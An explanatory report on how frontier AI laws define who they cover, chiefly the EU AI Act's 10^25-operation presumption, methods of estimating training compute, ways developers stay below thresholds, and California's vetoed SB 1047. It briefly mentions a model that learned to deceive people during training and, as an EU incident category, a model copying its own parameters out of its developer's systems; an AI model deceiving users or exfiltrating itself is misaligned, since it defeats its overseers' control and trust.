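# Thresholds and tiers in the regulation of frontier AI developers

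## Background: who a rule covers, and how training compute is counted

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law on companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are few such companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the United States at five to ten. They are far outnumbered by start-ups, universities, firms that adapt somebody else's model, and ordinary businesses that use AI for a single task. By August 2026 three US states had enacted laws on how frontier developers manage safety, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026), and Congress was considering several bills. The European Union had legislated earlier, with its AI Act of 2024. For each of these laws, lawmakers have to decide who is covered before they can set the requirements.

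*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) addresses whether a law should state a broad principle, such as that frontier systems be safe and secure, or a specific rule, such as a testing protocol that developers must follow. This question is easily confused with that of which firms the law should cover, but a legislature could choose well between principles and rules and still cover the wrong firms.

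Regulations usually use a threshold to determine which firms they cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that the state's governor had asked for advice, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such rules are common outside AI. Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, a business with less than $500,000 in annual revenue is exempt from certain record-keeping duties. Federal workplace safety rules partly exempt firms with ten employees or fewer from keeping injury logs. Firms can also check in advance whether they exceed a published threshold, which they can't do when the decision is left to officials' discretion. ARI, for example, describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria that it has not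 specified.

### Three designs

A legislature can write one rule for everyone in the field. The argument for doing so is that it protects people equally: a person harmed by an AI system has the same claim whether a large company or a start-up built it. A single rule also leaves no gaps between categories that could let a dangerous product escape regulation, and it gives companies no reason to appear small on paper. The drawback is that it burdens people who pose little risk. Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, came close to this design. It would have required developers, distributors and users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system that materially affected a consumer's access to services or jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's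 algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Even this bill distinguished by size, since it exempted small businesses that used AI.

The opposite design is a separate rule for a few developers, with nothing new for the rest. The argument for it is that the heaviest duties fall where the risk is greatest and where a company can afford lawyers and testers, while start-ups carry on as before. It also reduces the regulator's workload, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider important because they expect officials with technical knowledge of frontier AI to be scarce for years, whatever the budget. But the design depends heavily on where the line is drawn, because a dangerous developer that falls outside it has no duties under the rule.

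Setting minimum duties for every developer and adding more for a few leaves no one wholly outside the rule, and still puts the extra burden where the risk is greater. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, gives the example of a 2024 US proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers of models below a certain size would have had to register them and run standard tests, while developers of larger models would have had to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit. The drawback is complexity, because there are more thresholds to define and keep current, a growing firm has to notice when it moves from one tier to the next, and the regulator has to run two systems at once.

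*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that most risks rise gradually, while a threshold changes a developer's duties all at once. Under any design, two developers whose models differ by one per cent can therefore have quite different duties. Adding tiers makes each change smaller, but it also creates more thresholds that firms have reason to stay just below.

Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, describe two ways for a law to set its scope. It can start with a narrow definition and let officials add models it misses, or start with a broad one and let companies argue their way out. US copyright law takes the second approach for online platforms, where many companies face potential liability but those that show responsible conduct, for instance by taking down infringing material on notice, get a safe harbour. The choice matters because the first approach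 leaves regulators to find the missing models, while the second makes even harmless companies argue for an exemption.

The state has an easier starting point in fields where practitioners need a licence. Auditors and lawyers, for example, are listed on a register, must follow a professional code, and can lose the right to practise. AI engineers need no licence and have no binding code, so the law attaches duties to companies and models. Toner and Fist discussed licences to train frontier systems, but considered them hard to introduce at the time and suggested a registry of large models as a more workable start.

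An AI regulator may start without a list of the companies it regulates, and it often depends on companies to recognise that they fit a definition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points to an earlier New York rule on AI that left companies alone to decide whether it covered them. The result was what researchers called "null compliance", in which firms did nothing and outsiders could not tell whether they had broken the rule or were not covered by it.

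### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A rule is over-inclusive when it binds parties who do not pose the risk the legislature had in mind, and under-inclusive when it leaves out parties who do. Heim and Koessler (2024) observe in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a low training compute threshold risks over-inclusion and a high one risks under-inclusion.

A single compute threshold can cover models that pose little risk and still miss dangerous ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that only two models had used more than 10^23 operations in training in 2017. By the time the article was written, more than 200 had, and the general-purpose models of that size had posed no extreme risks. The article also describes MegaSyn, a specialised tool for designing drug molecules. When its users reversed its goal of avoiding toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of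 candidate poisons within six hours, including known biochemical agents. Such specialised models can need very little compute. A general threshold low enough to cover them would also cover hundreds of ordinary chatbots, and moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both errors, a law has to use a measure more closely tied to the danger, or more than one measure.

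The more a law requires of developers, the more it matters if it covers harmless ones. Notifying the government takes a form and some staff time, but a developer that needs permission before release might be unable to release its product at all. For this reason, Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter that determines who reports and whose models get a closer look. The results of that closer look should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. On that view, a fairly low compute threshold is tolerable if crossing it triggers only light duties.

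Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier" that drafters tend to mix up. It can mean the most advanced models at any given moment, a group whose membership changes each year, or every model above some fixed level of risk, a group that only grows and will come to include models far behind the best. A fixed number in a statute creates the second kind of group, even where the legislature had the first in mind.

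### What the line can measure

A model-based threshold uses a property of the model, most commonly its training compute, though the cost of the training run is another option. This kind of threshold is convenient because developers budget for a run before starting it, so they know in advance whether the law will apply. How well compute indicates danger is disputed, and California's legislation intensified that dispute. The weakness of a model-based threshold is that it depends on a definition of "the model". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers are working on models that keep learning after release, and such a model would have no finished training run to measure.

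An entity-based threshold applies to a company based on traits such as its revenue, headcount or spending on AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for it. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does next, so regulators can examine the product. But a bank's failure of process can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some of the worst failures, such as the theft of an algorithmic secret or sabotage by an employee, are not properties of any model.

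*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is much more skeptical of tests of company size. It argues that small firms can build influential and possibly risky models, with the Chinese company DeepSeek as its example, and that a headcount or revenue test may cover huge companies from other industries that are only trying AI out. This objection applies most strongly to general measures of size. A test of spending on AI, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would exclude those companies but would still miss a developer that reached the frontier cheaply.

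Use-based thresholds depend on what someone does with a system, such as screening job applicants or deciding on loans. The Texas bill used this type of threshold. These rules suit harms that arise in a particular setting, but they cover users more than developers. If a model has learned to deceive people during training, an employer who deploys it can hardly detect the fault, let alone fix it.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as skill at finding weaknesses in software, as shown by tests. It is the closest measure of what the legislature cares about, but it can only be applied late, because nobody can test a model fully until it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that if a finding of danger makes a developer subject to the law, the developer has a reason not to look.

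A law could instead count an AI model's users. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms, putting extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. But nobody knows how many users a model will have before its release, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may never know. Laws can also combine two measures, and whether a developer must exceed both or only one can matter as much as the numbers chosen. Requiring both covers fewer harmless firms than requiring either, but it also misses more dangerous ones.

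### Two ways to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in operations per second, is a different quantity. Even specialists sometimes confuse the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the threshold in a Californian bill as 10^26 operations "per second", but the bill counted total operations. According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full speed of 312 trillion a second. At that rate, a single chip would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26, the threshold that President Biden set in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked.

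Developers often don't disclose a model's total training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable models, describes two approaches on its methods page, *Estimation*.

The first works from the size of the model and of its training data. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its data come in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working back through the network to correct the parameters takes about four more. Hence the rule of thumb:

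training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If the developer trains on the data twice, the figure doubles. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts. If the same model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would fall to 3.6 × 10^24.

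The second approach works from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips fall short of their top speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical utilisation for large training runs. At 40 per cent, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second each would perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations in 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds).

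That developer would be just over a threshold of 10^26. If utilisation were 30 per cent, however, the total would be 7.8 × 10^25, well below the threshold, and at 50 per cent it would be 1.3 × 10^26. A developer can read its actual utilisation from its own logs, but an outsider has to assume a figure, so Epoch AI prefers the count by size when it has the details. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) accept either method, with an error of up to 30 per cent. Outside estimates are much less precise. Epoch AI treats the estimates in which it has most confidence as accurate to within a factor of three, so if it publishes 5 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from under 2 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26.

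Heim and Koessler do not think the exact method of counting matters much, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, going from 10^25 to 10^26 takes about twenty months, and a 30 per cent error amounts to two or three months of growth. This is a fair point about the industry as a whole, but the method still matters to a firm close to the threshold, or to a regulator in dispute with one. Neither formula settles whether operations such as fine-tuning or generating artificial training data belong in the total, so each law must define that for itself. Toner and Fist expect developers to find creative ways of accounting if strict duties depend on the total. They cite the American rule that banks report transactions above $10,000, which led many customers to split large sums into smaller ones.

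### Four invented developers

Real developers seldom publish all the figures that these tests require, so four invented ones help to compare one AI law with another.

| Developer | Money | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion annual revenue; $50 billion of AI spending in three years | 5 × 10^26 operations |
| B | No revenue; $3 billion spent | 2 × 10^26 operations |
| C | $200 million annual revenue | 8 × 10^24 operations; open-weight; distilled from a larger model |
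| D | $300 billion annual revenue, from retail | Another company's open-weight model of 2 × 10^26 operations, which D fine-tunes with 10^24 |

A is the company most drafters have in mind and is large by every measure. B is a young laboratory funded by investors. It trains models at frontier scale, but a revenue test alone would not cover it.

C's model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run or alter it. C trained it on the outputs of a larger model, a method called distillation, and so came close to the frontier in ability with about one-sixtieth of the operations that A used. A count of the operations in C's own training run includes almost none of those used to train the larger model.

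D is a retailer with more revenue than the other three together, and it has never trained a large model. It fine-tuned a model that another company had published, which means that it trained the finished model a little further on its own material, perhaps product descriptions and customer queries. The fine-tuning took 10^24 operations, half of one per cent of the model's total. If the law counts only those operations, D ranks below even C, but if it counts everything that went into the model, D's total is 2.01 × 10^26, just above B's.

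## The EU AI Act: a presumption at 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", which is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be from any country, and the model can be free. All providers of these models share one set of duties, and those whose models carry "systemic risk" have a second set as well. The Act separates the two groups mainly by training compute and does not consider the developer's revenue.

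### What each tier requires

Article 53, as reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, gives every provider four duties. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

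Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to write the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about the data used to train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this exemption narrowly. They guide the Commission's enforcement but do not bind providers or courts. Under them, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or makes large users negotiate separate terms. The provider may sell optional support as long as the model stays free. The exemption ends once the model enters the systemic-risk tier.

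Article 55 sets out the added duties for that tier, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises them. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The Commission counts a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's systems as a serious incident. The duties last for the model's whole life, which the Commission considers to begin with the main training run, well before release.

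The lower tier mostly requires paperwork, while the upper tier requires staff who can test a frontier model and protect it from theft. Heim and Koessler wanted compute to serve only as a first filter, but the Act ties the safeguards directly to the compute threshold. A review of whether the model belongs in the upper tier comes later, and usually only if the provider requests it.

### A presumption that providers can contest

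Under Article 51, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is hard to establish before a model exists, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if the compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 operations. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describes the number as an initial threshold.

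The level of ability that the Commission counts as "most advanced" rises with each generation of models, while the threshold stays at 10^25 operations. The Act thus contains both of the meanings of "frontier" that Toner and Fist separated. Providers can contest the presumption, and as the largest training runs grow, a provider whose model only just exceeds the threshold has an increasingly good argument that its model is not among the most advanced.

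The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run starts. A provider that expects to exceed 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, state the total to two significant figures and explain how it calculated that figure. A provider with a lower estimate must keep counting for as long as it develops the model, since later fine-tuning can push the total over the threshold.

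When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to add details of the model's architecture and data. It then considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold and how the model compares with the best available. It doesn't accept arguments based on safeguards. In its view, a model with dangerous abilities still poses systemic risk even if its safeguards are good, and the safeguards are a way of complying with Article 55.

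Filing an argument does not suspend the duties, so even a small laboratory with a good case must start complying, and pay for it, while it waits for the Commission's decision. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider has been in the upper tier since the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

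### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also put a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations in the upper tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts that the Act set up to advise the Commission. The criteria are in an annex. Prighter's *Annex XIII* gives the first few, which are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the compute, for which the Commission may substitute estimates of cost, time or energy. The remaining criteria, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are the model's types of input and output, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and its reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

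The duties of a designated model's provider start when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. The Commission can also designate a model because its provider exceeded 10^25 operations and failed to report it. In that case, the provider owes the duties from the moment it met the condition, and it may have to pay a fine.

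Designation can cover some of the models that any single threshold would miss, but only if they are general-purpose. A specialised tool for designing molecules, such as MegaSyn, would be outside both tiers however dangerous its output. The power also depends on the Commission noticing a model whose provider had no duty to report it.

### Changing the number, and enforcing it

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it makes under a power in the statute, without reopening the whole law. The Act mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but these can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms get more ability from the same compute, so the number should fall if the aim is to cover every model above some level of danger. More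 efficient hardware lets more developers exceed 10^25 each year, so the number should rise if the aim is to cover only the leaders. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25. It marks no amendment to the article from the Digital Omnibus, the package that revised other parts of the Act that year.

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

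Revenue therefore still affects the penalties. Developer A, with $40 billion in annual revenue, could be fined up to $1.2 billion. Developer B has the same duties but no revenue, so its maximum fine is €15 million, about 0.5% of what it has spent. For a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet, an order to withdraw the model is a more serious threat than the fine.

Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice that the AI Office and the member states' representatives have judged adequate. Those that do not sign must explain how they comply by other means. The Commission has told them to expect more requests for information, because it will know less about what they do.

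### Which operations count

Both tiers apply only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under its guidelines, the European Commission will normally regard a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission derived this figure from models with about one billion parameters, a size the Act's preamble had used as an example. Training the eight models it examined had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The Commission had first proposed a different figure, based partly on smaller models from universities and non-profits, but then decided that these were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

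The 10^23 figure is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A model that used 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather, while a versatile model that used fewer than 10^23 can be.

For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The main run counts, and so does fine-tuning. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a developer gains nothing on paper by training with rougher arithmetic. Several other items are less obvious:

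| Use of compute | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Generating artificial training data that stays private | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Generating artificial training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Training a larger model that serves as the teacher in distillation | No |
| Training a separate model to score the main model's answers | No |
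| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the operations used to generate all 100, since it needed the whole batch to find the ten. In the Commission's view, failed experiments don't count, because they contribute to the model only through what researchers learn from them. Excluding safety tests also avoids giving developers close to the threshold a reason to run fewer of them.

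The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main training run as part of the same model. The operations therefore accumulate, and a provider cannot restart the count by calling each version a new model.

### Companies that modify a model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the final text makes explicit that this rule never applies to the original developer.

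The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more operations on a large model than on a small one. A fixed number would have covered trivial changes to large models and missed thorough changes to small ones. If the original model was in the lower tier, the new provider only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original was in the upper tier, the law presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the new provider takes on all the duties of that tier, including notification.

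Few companies use close to a third of a model's original compute to modify it. When the rule was still a draft, the AI Office assumed that no existing modification would put a company in the upper tier, according to the legal news service Out-Law. Some evidence suggests that the fraction is high. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found that fine-tuning improved a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it used 14.4 per cent of the original compute. They suggested that US rules should count fine-tuning that uses at least 15 per cent. But a gain of 2 per cent is small, and the Commission was looking for a change large enough that the original provider could not have foreseen its effect on the risks.

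If a company that modifies a model can't estimate how much compute was used to train the original, it must use a third of the relevant legal threshold in place of a third of the original's compute. For a model in the upper tier, that is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The substitute is much stricter for the largest models. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a third of the actual compute would be 6.7 × 10^25, twenty times as much. A company that plans to modify a very large model heavily therefore has a good reason to find out its training compute first.

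### Staying under the threshold on paper

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, objects that a compute threshold encourages providers to optimise models to fall below it without making them less dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos examined four ways to stay below the threshold and proposed a counting rule for each. They wrote with both the AI Act and President Biden's executive order in mind, before the Commission published its guidelines.

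Fine-tuning was mainly a gap in the American order, which did not make clear whether it counted. Under the AI Act it does.

Distillation and similar ways of reusing a trained model leave a larger gap, because neither the Act nor the guidelines count the original model's training compute toward the new model's total. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators assume these methods reduce the training compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. A distilled model that used 2 × 10^24 operations could then count as 2 × 10^25 and fall in the upper tier.

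A developer can also enlarge a small trained model and continue training it, which takes fewer operations than training the large model from the start. Pistillo and Villalobos put the reduction at 20 to 76 per cent. At 76 per cent, a developer would need 2.4 × 10^24 operations to train a model that would otherwise take 10^25. The Commission's rules count the operations used to produce the small model's parameters as well as those used in later training, but they do not adjust the total for the reduction.

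The fourth method moves compute from training to use. A model can often give better answers if it spends more operations on each one, for example by working through a problem at length or trying several solutions. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using a hundred to a thousand times more compute per answer than would normally be efficient can replace about 99 per cent of the training compute. For mathematics and coding, they think an even larger increase can replace 99.9 per cent or more. They want regulators to take the compute spent on answers into account. This is difficult because much of it depends on users, who may run the same model briefly for one question and for hours on another, while the provider has to notify the Commission before training begins.

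FIZ Karlsruhe, a German institute for scientific information, raised a related problem in the Commission's consultation. A system can look up relevant documents and pass them to a model along with the question, which markedly improves the answers without adding to the model's training compute. With this method, a model outside the definition of general-purpose AI could match or beat one inside it.

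Pistillo and Villalobos admit that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings. Multiplying every distilled model's compute by ten would also cover many models that gained far less than that from their teacher. Compute is appealing largely because both sides can calculate it in advance, and a correction factor that a provider can dispute takes away much of that appeal. For a few suspicious cases, designation under Annex XIII seems a better tool, since it lets the Commission consider what the model can do.

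*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) takes a simpler approach, at least in its first principle, which is to count everything a project expends. Taken literally, this would include the failed experiments that the Commission leaves out, and it would give developers less room to relabel part of a training run as research. It would also make a wasteful laboratory look more dangerous than an efficient one with an identical model. When the paper appeared, its authors knew of only two other open sets of guidelines for such accounting, the Commission's draft and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies.

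The Commission's own rules could also let some models avoid the presumption. Operations spent generating publicly accessible synthetic data do not count, so a developer could apparently lower its total by publishing the data, although its competitors could then use them. The rules also permit an error of 30 per cent, so a developer could honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 operations when the true figure is 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

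### How many models will exceed it

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed fixed thresholds by the end of each year to 2028. They started from the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of two estimates. The first, 3.4-fold, comes from a detailed study of chips and data centres and has three times the weight of the second, 6.3-fold, which comes from past training runs. They assumed that developers would spend 40 per cent of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

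Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90 per cent of all training compute, and models in the next size band down used about a tenth as much. They assumed that this pattern would continue, and let the largest model's share of the total vary between 5 and 50 per cent. In 2023 the largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25 operations, out of a total of 1.35 × 10^26 for all the models in the database. For each year, they filled every size band with random models until its compute ran out, and counted how many models exceeded each threshold. They repeated this 1,000 times.

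| By the end of | Above 10^25: median (90% interval) | Above 10^26: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast's early figures fit the counts reasonably well. Pistillo and Villalobos found around 20 models above 10^25 in Epoch AI's database at the end of December 2024, and none above 10^26. Kumar and Manning later found 24 above 10^25 for the same year. Their count was higher partly because models enter the database some months after their release. By mid-April 2025 Epoch AI counted 30 above 10^25, six of them from the previous two months, and two above 10^26. If that rate of three a month had continued, the total above 10^25 would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, which is above the median forecast but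 within the interval.

Kumar and Manning also ran their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. This is limited support, because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. The database also leaves out less prominent models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high. However, the number of models above 10^25 differs from the number covered by the Act, because some are available only in China, some produce only images or video and may not qualify as general-purpose, and the Commission may accept a provider's argument or change the threshold.

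The growth is a problem for the regulator as much as for developers. If the median estimate is right, the AI Office will have about seven times as many models above the threshold at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2024, and many of them will be far behind the best.

Kumar and Manning therefore tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. If a law covered new models within a factor of ten of that run, the median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. A band of about a factor of three would cover six to eight. The forecast intervals are wide, but neither count trends upward. A moving threshold would suit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is also relative to the best models. But it would be harder to plan around, because a developer's duties would depend on the size of its competitors' runs, which they often keep secret.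 Duties that applied to a model this year would also not apply to an equally capable model next year. Kumar and Manning leave open whether a fixed or a moving threshold is better, since that depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

South Korea set a fixed threshold ten times as high, at 10^26 operations, the same figure that appears in US state laws. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems whose training compute reaches this threshold, which is set by decree, and to run a risk-management system for safety incidents. By Kumar and Manning's median projections, 10^26 would cover about a third as many models as the EU's threshold at the end of 2026 and about half as many at the end of 2028, so a higher threshold delays the growth in coverage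 without stopping it.

### The four developers under the Act

Developer A's training compute is fifty times the threshold, and Developer B's is twenty times the threshold. If they offer their models in the EU, both are in the upper tier, and neither could plausibly argue that its model is far from the most advanced. B's lack of revenue does not change its duties.

C trained its model with 8 × 10^24 operations, which puts it in the lower tier. Because the model is open-weight, C may also be exempt from the documentation duties if its licence meets the Commission's conditions. The operations used to train the teacher model do not count towards C's total, but those the teacher used to produce C's training material do, unless the material is publicly accessible. If the teacher uses 400 billion parameters for each token, producing a token takes about 8 × 10^11 operations. Producing 2.5 trillion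 tokens would then add 2 × 10^24 operations, bringing C's total to 10^25, and any more would put C in the upper tier. If the teacher belongs to another company, C may have to guess the teacher's size. The tenfold correction that Pistillo and Villalobos propose would put C in the upper tier by treating its model as equivalent to one trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. Even without that correction, the Commission could designate C's model as upper-tier if tests showed it to be close to the frontier.

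D, the retailer, fine-tuned its model with 0.5 per cent of the original compute, far below the threshold of a third. It used 10^24 operations, which is also below the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 that would apply if D could not find out the model's size. So D does not become the provider of a new model, and the duties stay with the company that published the original.

The one exception does not depend on compute. If the publisher had clearly forbidden use of the model in the EU, and D obtained it elsewhere and built it into a service for European customers, the Commission would regard D as the model's provider. D, a retailer that has never trained a large model, would then have to evaluate and secure one trained with twenty times the threshold amount of compute.

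## California: from a compute and cost test to a compute and revenue test

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American AI policy with President Biden's executive order of October 2023. According to Heim and Koessler, companies training a model above that threshold, or planning to, had to tell the government, report how they protected the model's parameters, and share the results of their adversarial tests. Caputo (2025) adds in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the order had another threshold for very large data centres, and that its drafters expected the Secretary of Commerce to replace both numbers. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025. By then, California's legislature had used 10^26 in a bill.

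### SB 1047: compute and cost together

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have regulated developers of "covered models". Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to price the compute at the average market rate for cloud computing when training began, even if they owned their chips. Wages and the price of data would not have counted.

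The training run in the background section used 100,000 chips for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours, to perform 1.04 × 10^26 operations. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the run costs $144 million and the bill covers the model. If the price falls to $1.30, the same run costs about $94 million and the bill no longer covers the model.

Supporters presented the cost test as protection for smaller companies. Their website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have little or no new duty. Wiener made the same defence, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). A compute threshold alone would not have protected smaller companies for long because, as Heim and Koessler point out, cheaper computing brings less wealthy developers above a fixed number of operations every year. The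 cost test would exempt these developers once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million. Its disadvantage is that a lower training cost does not make a model less dangerous.

The cost test also limited how far officials could extend the bill's coverage. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but according to the law blog Inside Global Tech, it could not have changed the dollar figure, which would only have risen with inflation. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the commentator thezvi reassured developers below the dollar figures that only a new law could make the bill apply to them. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, a run of that size would have cost about $14 million at $2 an hour, and its developer would still have had no duties.

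Under a separate test for fine-tuning, a company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Unlike the fraction in the EU's guidelines, the compute threshold was a fixed number, so it equalled 30 per cent of the compute of a model trained with 10^26 operations but only 6 per cent for one trained with 5 × 10^26.

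Below the fine-tuning threshold, the original developer had to take reasonable care that altered copies of its model did not pose an unreasonable risk. Read literally, however, the odd wording covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded most fine-tuned copies.

The bill applied all its duties to every developer of a covered model, with no lighter tier for those only just above the thresholds. Before training began, developers needed protection against theft, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, they would also have needed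 an outside audit every year.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he argued could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology" when smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

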